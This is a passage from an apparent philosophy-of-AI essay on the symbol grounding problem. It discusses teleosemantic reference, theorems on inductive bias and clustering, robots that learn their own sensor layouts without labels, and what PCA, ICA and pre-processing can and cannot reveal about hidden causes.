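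They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four connect one representation to another without explaining how the second connects to the world. They allow a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit. Harnad's solution is a form of sensorimotor grounding, so they consider it incomplete. Tying "horse" to a sensory code gives the word a reference only if the code already refers to horses.

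Harnad could reply that his filters respond to horses and not merely to other codes. That is true, but then the causal link to horses grounds the code, and it makes no difference that the code is sensory. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the only relevant kind of grounding but considers the problem unsolved.

### Causes and functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt two conditions for reference from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by what it is for.

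The first condition is that the state carries information about something in the world through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. This is easy to meet, since every effect carries information about its causes. It also leaves no room for error. If smoke from a machine at a concert makes the audience think there is a fire, only the audience is mistaken.

The second condition is therefore that the state has the function of carrying that information. As in Millikan's proposal, the function comes from history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why animals still have hearts. Learning can similarly confer functions by keeping the internal states that contribute to success.

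Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions. Their activity depends on edges in the scene, later stages use it to guide behaviour, and evolution preserved the cells for that reason. Some drawings create the illusion of a triangle whose sides are not there. If the cells respond to such a side, they fail to perform their function, which makes the response a misrepresentation.

Choe and colleagues describe two brains that are in the same state while looking at different lines. According to teleosemantics, the two states could still be about different things, because different lines caused them and explain why each brain came to rely on them. Their argument therefore shows that an agent cannot work out what its code is about by examining the code, but it does not show that the code is about nothing.

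The reliance on history has an odd consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. Suppose an untrained language model happened, by chance, to have the same internal numbers as a trained one. It would give the same answers, but its states would refer to nothing until further training gave them a function. Anyone who thinks meaning depends on how a system works now will see this as a reason to doubt the theory.

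For ordinary language models, they think both conditions can hold. The causal link runs through the people who wrote the text. Such indirect links are common, since most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any. The function can come from later training in which human judges prefer factually accurate answers, because states survive this training partly by helping the model get things right.

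In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary of the paper, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objects that engineers also adjust the internal states of a simple industrial controller until those states guide successful behaviour. The theory may well imply that such a controller's states have a little reference. That would make grounding in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense a modest achievement, but it would not contradict them, since they say that a system can have grounded states without understanding anything.

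Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the new version of the problem but finds this picture of reference too simple. People tell whether a speaker's "Paris" refers to the city in France or the one in Texas by how the speaker answers questions, draws distinctions and accepts corrections, not by inspecting a link in the speaker's head. Rhee calls the whole pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses a "referential profile". On this account, language models can have a derivative form of reference because human practice leaves traces in text and training turns those traces into stable numerical relations.

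This defence of language models does not extend to the naive agent, because the agent's input does not come from people who already mean something by it. The agent meets the first condition more directly than a language model does, because its sensors respond to the world without human intermediaries. The second condition is harder for it to meet, because no judges reward its states for being accurate.

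### What a compressed code is about

The two conditions can be applied to a simple case of dimensionality reduction. A robot has two sensors whose readings depend on the brightness of a lamp, L, and on an obstacle, O:

s₁ = L + O

s₂ = L − O

L varies evenly between 0 and 10. O is 1 when the obstacle is there, which is half of the time, and 0 otherwise, independently of L. Principal component analysis, a standard method, replaces the two readings with the single combination that varies most, which here is proportional to their sum, s₁ + s₂ = 2L. This preserves about 97 per cent of the variation but loses all information about the obstacle.

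The sum meets the first condition, since the lamp causes it to vary, but it is doubtful whether it has the function of carrying information about the lamp. The method selected the sum because it varies, and would have selected it even if a loose wire had affected both readings in the same way. The method's success depends on how well that one number can reconstruct the two readings. If the sum is about anything, it seems to be about the readings, and an error would be a poor reconstruction of them, not a false report about the lamp.

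Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that a model that receives images represents only patterns in the pixels unless it has the right learning history. They doubt that CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, has this history, because the matching task does not clearly favour states that track more of the world than matching requires.

One of their own arguments weakens this verdict. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network trained to predict a lot of text can do so more efficiently by tracking the situations than by memorising the descriptions. Something like this happened in Othello-GPT, a network that was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal record of which squares were the current player's, the opponent's or empty. When Neel Nanda and colleagues changed a square in that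 record, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

We can conclude at most that some forms of compression might select for states about the world, and that principal component analysis probably does not. One could argue, as with Othello, that the sum of the two readings is an efficient summary because the lamp drives both, and that the method in effect selected it for tracking the lamp. But the case for Othello is stronger because the game has fixed rules and a small set of possible positions, so a network can hardly predict legal moves well without keeping track of the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to produce reference only in limited domains like Othello, and principal component analysis does not even predict what comes next.

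Later use can give the sum the function it lacks. Suppose the lamp gives off heat, and the robot's learning procedure strengthens whichever connections between the sum and the motors prevent overheating. If a connection survives because the sum rises with the lamp, the sum acquires the function of indicating the lamp, even though the compression step has not changed. In a second robot that only stores the sum, it would have no such function, so the same number could be about a lamp in one robot and not in the other.

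This history is harder to establish than the robot's use of the sum. Experimenters can switch off a mechanism to see whether performance suffers, but this does not show why training retained it. Quigley and Maynard treat these as separate questions. In the grid world and in a pilot study of ready-made word vectors, they found evidence that a mechanism contributed to present performance, but they could not confirm that training had retained it because of that contribution.

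A grounded code need not correspond to any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that artificial systems may have partly or wholly "alien" contents, because their training and standards of success differ so much from ours. A robot might rely on a code that tracks a mixture of heat, glare and distance for which people have no word. An engineer who couldn't match the code to a familiar object would be wrong to conclude that it was about nothing. Laflaquière observes that a human has to recognise the cat in an unlabelled feature. That observation therefore concerns how people find out what a feature tracks, and it leaves open whether the feature is about anything for the machine.

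## Why unlabelled data do not sort themselves into categories

*Grounding Perception* takes as its second premise that an agent can interpret an input only through prior knowledge, labels or categories. Several theorems seem to support this, because they show that data alone do not determine which inputs belong together or what to expect next. A learner needs an inductive bias to decide either. But that bias can be much less than a set of categories, and roboticists have built agents that learn a good deal about their own sensors and motors from a few general assumptions.

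### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe published a proof that a swan and a duckling have exactly as much in common as two different ducklings, if every possible predicate counts equally. A predicate is anything that is true or false of a thing, such as "is white".

An example with four inputs shows why. Suppose an agent has two sensors, each of which returns 0 (off) or 1 (on), so its possible inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Predicates that are true of exactly the same inputs count as one, so a predicate amounts to a yes or a no for each input. That makes 2⁴ = 16 predicates, including one true of every input and one true of none. A predicate shared by two inputs has a yes for both and can have either answer for each of the other two, so any two inputs share exactly 2² = 4 predicates.

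The readings 00 and 11 have something in common, since the two sensors match each other in both. Most people would still say that 00 is more like 01 than like 11, because 00 and 01 agree on the first sensor.

| True of both 00 and 01 | True of both 00 and 11 |
|---|---|
| The first sensor is off | The two sensors agree |
| At least one sensor is off | The first sensor is on or the second is off |
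| The first sensor is off or the second is on | The first sensor is off or the second is on |
| It is an input | It is an input |

The philosopher Ben Blumson discusses ways to avoid this result. For illustration, his paper *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) measures resemblance by dividing the number of predicates that two things share by the number that are true of at least one of them. In the example, 4 predicates are true of both inputs, 4 of only the first and 4 of only the second, so the resemblance is 4/12, or one third. It is the same for every pair, and for any larger finite number of objects.

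Counting only simple predicates does not solve the problem, because which predicates look simple depends on the code. With one number per sensor, "the second sensor is off" looks simpler than "the two sensors agree". Suppose a pre-processing step keeps the first number and replaces the second with 0 if the sensors agree and 1 if they differ. The input 11 becomes 10, and 10 becomes 11, while 00 and 01 stay as they are. The step loses no information, but "the two sensors agree" is now a statement about a single number, and "the second sensor is off" is a more complicated statement about both. The step also changes which inputs look similar. Before it, 00 differs from 11 in both numbers and from 10 in only one. After it, 00 differs from the recoded 11 in only one number and from the recoded 10 in both.

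We cannot use logic to pick out the right predicates either. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and" but rejected those formed with "not" or "or". Blumson, following John Bacon, argues that these rules exclude too much. "Red" is true of exactly the same things as "red, or both red and square", so it is also an "or" property. If we apply Armstrong's rules strictly, nothing has more than one property, and any two different things have nothing in common.

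Blumson prefers to keep all the predicates and give them different weights. "Red and square" then counts for at least as much as "red", and "red" for at least as much as "red or square". Philosophers disagree about where such weights come from. David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, while Nelson Goodman thought a property's importance depends on who is comparing things and why. Even if Lewis is right, a naive agent would have to find out which properties are more natural.

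Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until somebody specifies in what respect they are similar. At an airport, a bystander might sort the luggage by shape and colour, a pilot might sort the same luggage by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. A naive agent that compares its inputs number by number is also comparing them in a particular respect, which is determined by how its sensors are wired.

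### Learning without bias

Goodman's best-known example concerns prediction. In a simplified version, an emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald dug up in 2101 will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue emeralds and his ugly duckling as examples of the same kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

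The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a similar point about learning machines in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Suppose a teacher tells the agent with two sensors that 00 belongs to a category and that 01 and 10 do not. Only two of the 16 possible categories fit these examples, one containing 00 alone and the other containing both 00 and 11. An agent with no bias has no reason to prefer either, so it cannot classify 11.

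More examples do not help the agent classify inputs it has not seen. An agent with ten binary sensors has 1,024 possible inputs. If the teacher classifies 1,023 of them, two categories still fit, one that includes the last input and one that excludes it. With fewer examples, more categories fit, and exactly half of them include any given new input.

Mitchell's argument does not depend on who supplies the answers, so it also applies to the naive agent, which lacks the teacher that Mitchell's learner has. An agent that tries to predict whether a sensor will come on when it turns its head gets the answer a moment later from the sensor itself. After a thousand turns, each in a different situation, half the rules that fit its experience will predict that the sensor comes on in the next new situation, and half will predict that it stays off. Agents that learn by moving, which Laflaquière and his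 co-authors favour, therefore need bias just as much as passive learners do.

### Three conditions on clustering

Suppose that the agent has settled on its weights and can calculate a distance between any two inputs. It still has no categories. To get some, it could use a clustering method, which sorts data points into groups without labels. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg set out three conditions that a method working from distances might be expected to meet:

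- Scale invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged. It should not matter whether the distances are in centimetres or inches.
- Richness means that the method can produce any possible division of the points, given suitable distances.
- Consistency means that the groups stay the same if points within a group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart.

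Kleinberg proved that no method meets all three conditions. Richness requires the method to put every point in its own group for some set of distances D, and all the points in one group for another set E. If we multiply the distances in E by a large enough number that each exceeds the corresponding distance in D, scale invariance requires the method to still return a single group. But we could also get these enlarged distances by starting from D and moving the separate points further apart, so consistency requires the method to keep every point in its own group, which contradicts the previous result.

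One simple family of methods joins the closest points first and continues until a stopping rule applies. Take the readings 1, 2, 10 and 11 cm. A rule that stops at two groups puts 1 with 2 and 10 with 11, but it can never find three groups, so it lacks richness. A rule that joins points less than 3 units apart produces the same two groups, but if the readings were converted to millimetres, it would leave all four separate.

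A third rule joins points that are closer together than a quarter of the largest distance in the data. It works in any unit and can produce any grouping, but it violates consistency. It keeps the readings 0, 4 and 12 apart, because a quarter of the largest distance is 3. If the last reading moves to 20, the limit rises to 5 and the rule joins 0 and 4, although neither has moved.

Consistency is the most doubtful of the conditions. If the points in one group contract into two tight clusters, a sensible method might well split the group, which would violate consistency. Dropping consistency removes the contradiction but leaves many methods that group the same data differently, and the agent or its designer must still choose between them. Le Hir and colleagues made such a choice when they used k-means. Their method lacks richness because it fixes the number of groups in advance, and Kleinberg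 showed that k-means also violates consistency.

These results leave little doubt that a learner needs some bias, but they do not show that the bias has to consist of categories. The rule "join points less than 3 units apart" is a bias, and it does not mention edges, walls or cats. Mitchell's examples of bias include knowledge of the subject, but also a preference for simple generalisations. The theorems also do not establish how much bias an agent needs before it can learn something useful. Building an agent is a better way to find out.

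### A robot with 29 unlabelled sensors

David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers, then at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted to know how a creature could learn to use a body whose sensors and motors it did not understand. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, simulated a robot in a room 6 metres long and 4 metres wide. Ten times a second, a learning program receives 29 numbers from the robot:

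- Twenty-four come from a ring of distance sensors with a range of one metre, one of which is broken and always returns 0.2.
- One gives the battery voltage.
- Four form a compass that switches on one number for north, south, east or west.

The program sends back two numbers, which set the speeds of the robot's left and right treads. It is told how many numbers it receives and sends, and that nothing changes when both motor numbers are zero, but not what any of the numbers means.

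At first the program chooses a motor command at random, holds it for a second and then chooses another. After five minutes it has 3,000 sensory inputs, and it compares every pair of sensors in two ways. One measure is the average difference between their readings at the same moment:

d₁(i, j) = average over time of |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)|

The other measure compares how often each sensor returns each value. This would separate a touch sensor, which returns only 0 or 1, from a light sensor, which also returns the values in between.

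Two sensors count as similar if they are close on both measures. "Close" means less than twice as far apart as either sensor is from its own nearest neighbour. By this test, the sensor at the front of the ring is similar only to the two on either side of it. A sensor at the back faces another part of the room, so its readings may be quite different. The program still puts the front and back sensors in one group, because each sensor is similar to the next all the way round the ring.

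All 23 working distance sensors ended up in one group, with nothing else in it. The broken sensor, the battery and each of the four compass sensors ended up alone, although a person would have put the compass sensors together.

To work out how the 23 sensors are arranged, the program then looks for a position for each one such that the distance between any two equals d₁. An exact fit for 23 points can require 22 dimensions, so the program checks how much of the variation each dimension accounts for and keeps only those before the steepest drop, which here leaves two. Finally, it gradually adjusts the positions until they fit the distances as closely as two dimensions allow. The result is a ring of sensors in the right order, with a gap where the broken one should be.

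Pierce and Kuipers repeated the experiment with a simulated camera that moved over a photograph of the Oregon coast. The camera had 25 light sensors in a square, and the same procedure arranged them in a two-dimensional grid.

The robot's movements produce the variety in its readings, but the program does not use its record of motor commands to group the sensors or find their layout. So a passive learner with a recording of the same readings could do both. Laflaquière maintains that an agent must know the layout of its sensors to detect an edge. Even if he is right, the agent can learn the layout instead of starting with it.

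### Finding out what the motors do

Once the sensors have positions, the program can detect movement across them. If the shortest reading passes from one sensor to the next and then to the one after that, something is moving round the ring. At each sensor, the program multiplies the rate at which the reading changes over time, Eₜ, by the slope of the readings across neighbouring sensors, Eₚ:

v = −EₜEₚ

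Suppose the readings get higher towards the right, and the reading at one sensor is falling. Then lower values are arriving from the left, so the pattern must be moving to the right. The formula gives the same direction, since Eₜ is negative and Eₚ is positive, which makes v positive.

The program learns what its commands do by trying each one many times in different places and averaging the movement that follows. In a room with four obstacles, it tried 100 commands over an hour. Principal component analysis then reduced the 100 average patterns to a few basic ones, with standard deviations of 1.40, 1.10, 0.27 and 0.22, so two patterns accounted for most of the variation. One is the pattern produced when the robot turns on the spot, in which everything shifts round the ring in the same direction, and the other is produced by forward movement.

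The program then looks for commands that produce these patterns. The command it found for turning was (−0.706, 0.707), which runs the treads in opposite directions. The command for moving forward was (0.728, 0.683), which runs them together at nearly the same speed. No command matched any of the remaining patterns, so the program identified two basic ways the robot could move. For the moving camera it found three: two directions of sliding and a rotation. It also found turning and advancing in a robot with a different drive, whose two motor numbers control those motions directly.

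Next, the program builds features out of the sensor readings and tests which of them it can control. Only one passes, a local minimum in the ring of distances, which a person would call the distance to a nearby wall. Turning on the spot does not affect this value. Moving forward reduces it if the minimum is in front of the robot, increases it if the minimum is behind, and leaves it constant if the minimum is directly to one side. The program uses these regularities to move forward while keeping the value steady, and corrects any drift with small turns. The robot then follows the wall, although nobody gave the program the concept of a wall.

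The program uses the points where such behaviours end as landmarks. In one demonstration, a person steered the robot round a room by choosing among its learned behaviours, and the program recognised a corner when the robot returned to it. Pierce and Kuipers then moved the robot to a T-shaped room, where what the program had learned about the robot's sensors and motors was still valid. They had it relearn wall-following there from scratch, and the behaviours it learned also worked in an empty rectangular room.

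### When the assumptions are false

The program assumes that neighbouring sensors usually give similar readings and that nothing in the room moves except the robot. It also assumes that as the robot moves, readings change smoothly almost everywhere, at a rate roughly proportional to the motor command. None of these general assumptions is a category, but each is a substantial claim about the world and the robot's body, and could be false.

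Pierce and Kuipers designed a room 6 metres long and half a metre wide to break the first of them. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring often gave similar readings there. The program still put all the distance sensors in one group, but their layout now seemed to require four dimensions instead of two, and the program calculated that the robot had three basic movements. In a circular room, the program identified turning and advancing correctly but found no feature it could control. The robot cannot go forward for long at a constant distance from a curved wall, as it can from a straight one, and the program classed the effect of moving forward as unpredictable.

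The program also has a lot of mathematics built in. In a short 2001 paper, *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues describe the original problem as a "very restricted version" of the general one. They acknowledge that the program's steering templates contain a significant amount of control engineering. Pierce and Kuipers chose feature-building methods that suited a ring of distance sensors, and expected the moving camera to need additional ones. The designers therefore contributed more to the program's wall-following than to its grouping and layout of the sensors.

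A later program needs less of this help. *Bootstrap learning of foundational representations* (Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, 2006) describes a method that learns a set of typical sensory inputs, then learns actions that carry the robot from one to another. In a simulated navigation task that takes about 300 small movements, the program needed as few as nine of these larger actions. But it learned the task by reinforcement, so unlike the original program, it needed a reward.

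### Scrambled pictures and mismatched sensors

Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007) whether a learner has to be told that pictures are two-dimensional. They imagined that somebody had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same unknown way. By comparing how pixels varied across about a thousand images, they could recover the approximate relative positions of about a thousand pixels. Their method assumes that pixels close together in a picture tend to vary in similar ways. It does not need movement, so the images can be separate photographs.

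The random pixel responses in Laflaquière's simulation pose a harder problem. Pierce and Kuipers's d₁ would work poorly on them because it compares the readings directly. In the three-celled eye described earlier, the first cell returns 2e + 1 and the second 3 − 4e. Even if both cells always face the same brightness, their readings differ by 2 in the dark and by 4 in full light.

A measure from information theory avoids this difficulty. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani, in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, define the distance between two sensors X and Y as follows:

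d(X, Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)

H(X|Y) is the average number of bits still needed to work out the reading of X when the reading of Y is known. For the two cells that face the same brightness, both terms are zero, because either reading determines the other. For two unrelated sensors with four equally likely readings each, the distance is 2 + 2 = 4 bits. The method now assumes only that neighbouring sensors share more information than distant ones, not that they give similar values.

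Olsson and his colleagues tested it on a real robot, Sony's AIBO dog, which moved its head at random in front of two desks. They reduced its camera image to 100 pixels and gave the program the pixel readings without their positions. To see whether the program depended on a square image, they also gave it only the pixels that formed a cross, a circle or a single row. The program correctly treated the row as one-dimensional and the other shapes as two-dimensional.

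The reconstructed layouts had an average error of 0.051 for the square, 0.075 for the cross and 0.057 for the circle, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random positions score about 0.52. When some pixels reported only red light, others only green and the rest only blue, the average error was 0.061. The layout of the square took shape within about 1,000 frames, or less than a minute of experience.

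The robot used this map to learn how each of eight head movements shifts the image, and then used this knowledge to follow a moving picture on a wall. It chose the right direction about 75% of the time from two frames and more than 90% of the time from ten. To detect motion, it used a standard method that assumes brightness varies smoothly from one pixel to the next, an assumption it had not needed when mapping its sensors.

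One reconstruction of the cross came out as a mirror image, turned by about 245 degrees. Olsson and colleagues point out that the robot can still learn to move with such a map, as long as it is consistent. An earlier experiment of theirs showed a more serious limit. A robot saw only vertical contours, so all the pixels in a column gave the same readings and the robot could not tell whether they were in different places. It worked out the full layout only after the experimenters moved it to a more normal environment.

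### What remains of the second premise

Learning needs something given in advance, but that need not be a set of categories. Pierce and Kuipers's program started without the categories "distance sensor", "turning" and "wall", and learned to treat the corresponding signals in appropriately different ways. If interpreting an input means grouping it usefully or predicting and steering what comes next, the program learned to interpret some of its input. It is harder to tell whether it also learned what caused the readings. Neither the program nor the AIBO could have identified whether its sensors responded to light, sound or pressure.

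The theorems also do not show that any particular assumption is necessary. Pierce and Kuipers assumed that neighbouring sensors have similar values. Olsson and his colleagues recovered the layout of a camera without that assumption, but they needed a weaker one, which another assumption might also replace.

The assumption that neighbouring sensors share information is a claim about the world, and in a world of vertical stripes it is not enough. A defender of the premise could therefore call it prior knowledge. But Laflaquière's own agents also rely on an assumption, that the world changes slowly. If such assumptions count as prior knowledge, his remedy would not work for a truly naive agent. If they do not count, a naive agent can have them, and its lack of labels and categories no longer implies that it cannot interpret its input.

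## What dimensionality reduction changes and what it leaves open

Even if a naive agent can learn from unlabelled input, it might gain nothing by compressing that input first. *Grounding Perception* claims, in premises 4 and 5 of its argument, that pre-processing only maps the input to another code, and that the agent can't learn from this mapping what the code stands for. Principal component analysis is simple enough that we can check both premises against it by hand.

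### Two sensors and one number

Suppose an agent has two sensors and subtracts each sensor's average from its readings, so that 0 means an average reading. Over time it finds these variances and covariances:

C = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

Each sensor has a variance of 5. The covariance of 4 is positive because the two readings tend to rise and fall together. The method finds the directions that C stretches without turning by solving Cw = λw. The direction (1, 1) is a solution with λ = 5 + 4 = 9, and (1, −1) is a solution with λ = 5 − 4 = 1. These eigenvalues are the variances along the two directions. They add up to 10, so an agent that stores only the coordinate along (1, 1) keeps 90% of the variance with half as many numbers.

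A reading of (3, 1) then becomes a single number:

(3 + 1) / √2 ≈ 2.83

Dividing by √2 gives the direction a length of 1. But (−1, −1) solves the equation just as well as (1, 1), and the data don't determine which sign to use. With (−1, −1), the same reading becomes −2.83.

The same ambiguity arose when researchers at Meta visualised the output of their image network DINOv3, which turns each small patch of a picture into 4,096 numbers. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) reduce these numbers to three components, displayed as red, green and blue. There are eight combinations of signs and six ways of matching components to colours, so one image has 48 possible versions. The researchers tried all 48 and published the one that looked most compelling.

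The number 2.83 is the same whether the sensors measure heat or light, and it is also the same in worlds that differ in more important ways. In one world, both sensors measure a lamp whose brightness has a variance of 4, and each sensor adds its own noise with a variance of 1, which produces the matrix C. The compressed number then accounts for 89% of the variation in the lamp's brightness, compared with 80% for either sensor alone, because some of the noise cancels out.

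In another world, a lamp raises both readings, while an obstacle raises one and lowers the other, as in the earlier example of the robot. If the lamp's contribution has a variance of 4.5 and the obstacle's has a variance of 0.5, the matrix is again C. Here the compression removes all information about the obstacle. An agent that knows only C cannot tell whether it has discarded noise or information about an obstacle.

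The result also depends on the units. If the first sensor reported the same quantity in numbers ten times as large, the matrix would be [[500, 40], [40, 5]]. The main component would then keep 99.6% of the variance, but it would consist almost entirely of the first sensor, with weights of 0.997 for the first and 0.080 for the second. An engineer who knows what the sensors measure can first put them on a sensible scale. A naive agent can give every sensor the same variance, but it would then be assuming that all its sensors matter equally.

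### Rotating the axes

An agent could keep both components and divide each by its standard deviation, which is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The components are then uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Statisticians call such data whitened. The reading (3, 1) has components 2.83 and 1.41, which become 0.94 and 1.41.

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the same reading becomes (−0.33, 1.67). The covariance matrix of whitened data is the identity matrix I, and for any rotation R,

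R I Rᵀ = R Rᵀ = I

The rotated data are therefore still white, and their averages are still zero. But if one axis followed the lamp and the other followed the obstacle before the rotation, each now follows a mixture of the two.

If the hidden sources have a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), more data will not help separate them, because means and covariances describe such data completely. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, also explain the problem by counting. With 100 sources and 100 sensors, there are 10,000 unknown mixing weights but only 5,050 distinct variances and covariances to calculate them from.

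Other distributions can remove the ambiguity. Suppose two lamps switch on and off independently, and write +1 for on and −1 for off. Only the original axes, with one lamp on each, give independent numbers. After a rotation of 45 degrees, for example, the agent receives the sum and the difference of the two values, each divided by √2. If the lamps match, the first number is ±1.41 and the second is 0. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is ±1.41. These numbers are uncorrelated but not independent, since if one is 0, the other cannot be.

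A sum of independent quantities usually has a distribution closer to a bell curve, or Gaussian, than the quantities themselves do. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore looks for the combinations of readings that are furthest from Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that this recovers the hidden sources if they are independent and non-Gaussian, they combine linearly, and there are as many sensors as sources. It does not recover their order, sign or scale.

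This result weakens premise 4. The first section of the argument treated pre-processing as exchanging one unknown law, φ_E, for another. But an agent that runs ICA successfully has worked out part of φ_E, how the lamps combine at its sensors, from its inputs alone. It now has one number for each lamp, which it did not have before, though it does not know that the sources are lamps or whether +1 means on or off.

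### A module that the agent cannot control

The case for premise 5 is stronger if the agent did not choose the transformation. Evolution has probably given brains fixed circuits that process signals before any learning, so a theory of perception that required raw input would not apply to animals. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) answers this objection by treating any module that the agent cannot control as part of its unknown body. If a module T sits between the sensors and the agent, the agent receives T(φ_E(M)) instead of φ_E(M). It has never encountered φ_E on its own, so for the agent the sensors and T together are equivalent to a different set of sensors.

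The human eye also compresses its input. More than a hundred million light-sensitive cells feed about a million fibres in the optic nerve, so the brain never receives an unreduced picture. But if a compressed signal is just the output of an unfamiliar sensor, so is a raw one, and an agent has no reason to regard either as closer to the world.

Laflaquière and colleagues want their approach to work with any code, as long as the transformation does not destroy information the agent needs. This condition is substantial because if a module passes on only the sum of two readings, the agent can never learn about an obstacle that affects only their difference, no matter how the agent moves. The argument also does not cover an agent that compresses its own input. Such an agent has both the readings and the code, so it can revise the compression if the code leaves out something important.

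### Losing information and making it usable

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to settle whether pre-processing can help. Let X be the input, Y anything the agent might want to know and t any transformation. Then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I denotes Shannon's measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem holds because anyone who can predict Y from t(X) can predict it equally well from X, by calculating t(X) first.

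The inequality applies to a fixed t, but a learned transformation can add information from earlier inputs. If a sensor has an unknown zero point, an agent can infer little from a reading of 7 about whether the lamp is brighter than usual. Once the agent has learned that the average is 4 and subtracts it, it can infer much more from the resulting 3. The agent's complete record already contained the average, so the subtraction adds no information to that record.

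Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, object that Shannon's measure assumes a receiver with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message contains as much information as the decrypted text for somebody who can do any amount of calculation. For everybody else, decryption makes a great difference. They define the information that a limited predictor can use as

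I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of prediction rules available to the learner. H_V(Y) is the learner's average uncertainty about Y when it uses the best of these rules without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is its average uncertainty when it may also use X. If V contains every possible rule, the definition reduces to Shannon's.

A small data set by Andy Clark and Chris Thornton shows the effect. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998) use it in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* to explain why some categories are hard to learn. It has six inputs, each with two numbers and a category of 0 or 1. The last column gives the size of the difference between the two numbers, which replaces them in a pre-processing step.

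| First number | Second number | Category | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The category is 1 exactly when the difference is 1. If the six inputs are equally likely, the category carries 1 bit, and both the pair of numbers and the difference determine it completely. A learner that can base its prediction on only one number at a time learns nothing about the category from the first number, since each value goes with category 0 half the time, and gets only 0.08 bits from the second. After pre-processing, the same learner gets the whole bit from the difference, even though pre-processing has discarded 1.13 of the 2.58 bits in the input.

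However, the step helps only with this category. If the learner needs to know whether the first number is 3, it gets 0.92 bits from the original input, where it can read the answer directly, but only 0.46 bits from the difference. Usable information is always about some particular Y, and the agent in *Grounding Perception* starts without one. Pre-processing cannot make an input more usable for every purpose, and an agent without a purpose cannot choose between the original input and the difference.

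### Does a learner of categories need a smaller input?

Pfeifer and Scheier argue that an agent in the real world can't learn categories unless it reduces its input. Their Khepera robot has eight infrared sensors, each with roughly a thousand possible values. That makes about 10²⁴ possible inputs, so the robot will hardly ever receive the same one twice. A single object also produces very different readings from different positions.

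As evidence, they describe an experiment by Stefano Nolfi. He put a Khepera robot in front of walls and small cylinders, recorded six of its sensors at 180 orientations and 20 distances, and trained networks to distinguish the two kinds of object. Although the networks received the correct answer for every example, those without a hidden layer classified only 22% of the patterns correctly, and those with four or eight hidden units averaged 35%. Random guessing would get half of the patterns right, so these figures are probably the percentage of positions from which a network could tell a wall from a cylinder.

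The experiment shows that labels are not always enough, which counts against the view that labels are all the naive agent lacks. It is weaker evidence that a learner needs a separate reduction step, because the networks were tiny, with eight hidden units, and some of the positions were out of the sensors' range, where no learner could have succeeded. Learning a category does require reduction in one sense, since the learner must give the same response to many inputs, but a larger network can do this reduction while it learns the category.

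Pfeifer and Scheier accept that internal processing can turn a hard problem into an easy one, as taking the difference does in the table. They prefer to have the robot move in ways that simplify its sensor input without a filter. When they recorded the robot's sensors from randomly chosen positions, they needed four dimensions to describe the systematic variation in the readings. They needed two while the robot approached an object and only one while it circled the object.

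Their argument therefore supports dimensionality reduction but not necessarily pre-processing. It conflicts with the suggestion that a smaller code is only a convenience. *Grounding Perception* itself recommends an unsupervised, lower-dimensional encoding as one of two ways to make the law φ manageable for the agent.

### Hidden causes that fit equally well

ICA worked on the two lamps because the mixture was linear. The effects of light, lenses and moving bodies rarely combine linearly, so researchers have tried to recover hidden sources s from readings x = f(s), where f can be almost any smooth, invertible function.

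Recovering independent sources from a nonlinear mixture is impossible in general if each sample is independent of the others. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), and in a longer article a year later, that there are infinitely many solutions unless something restricts the mixing function. Their construction extends one that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s.

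Doctors use something similar when they assess a child's weight. Instead of the weight itself, they may give the percentage of children of the same height who weigh less. This percentage is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and this percentage together also determine the child's weight, so they meet every requirement for a pair of independent hidden sources.

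But one could just as well start with weight and calculate what percentage of children of that weight are shorter, or start with any smooth combination of height and weight. Each choice gives two independent numbers from which to reconstruct the data, but their independence is no reason to think that any of them correspond to the real causes, such as diet and inheritance.

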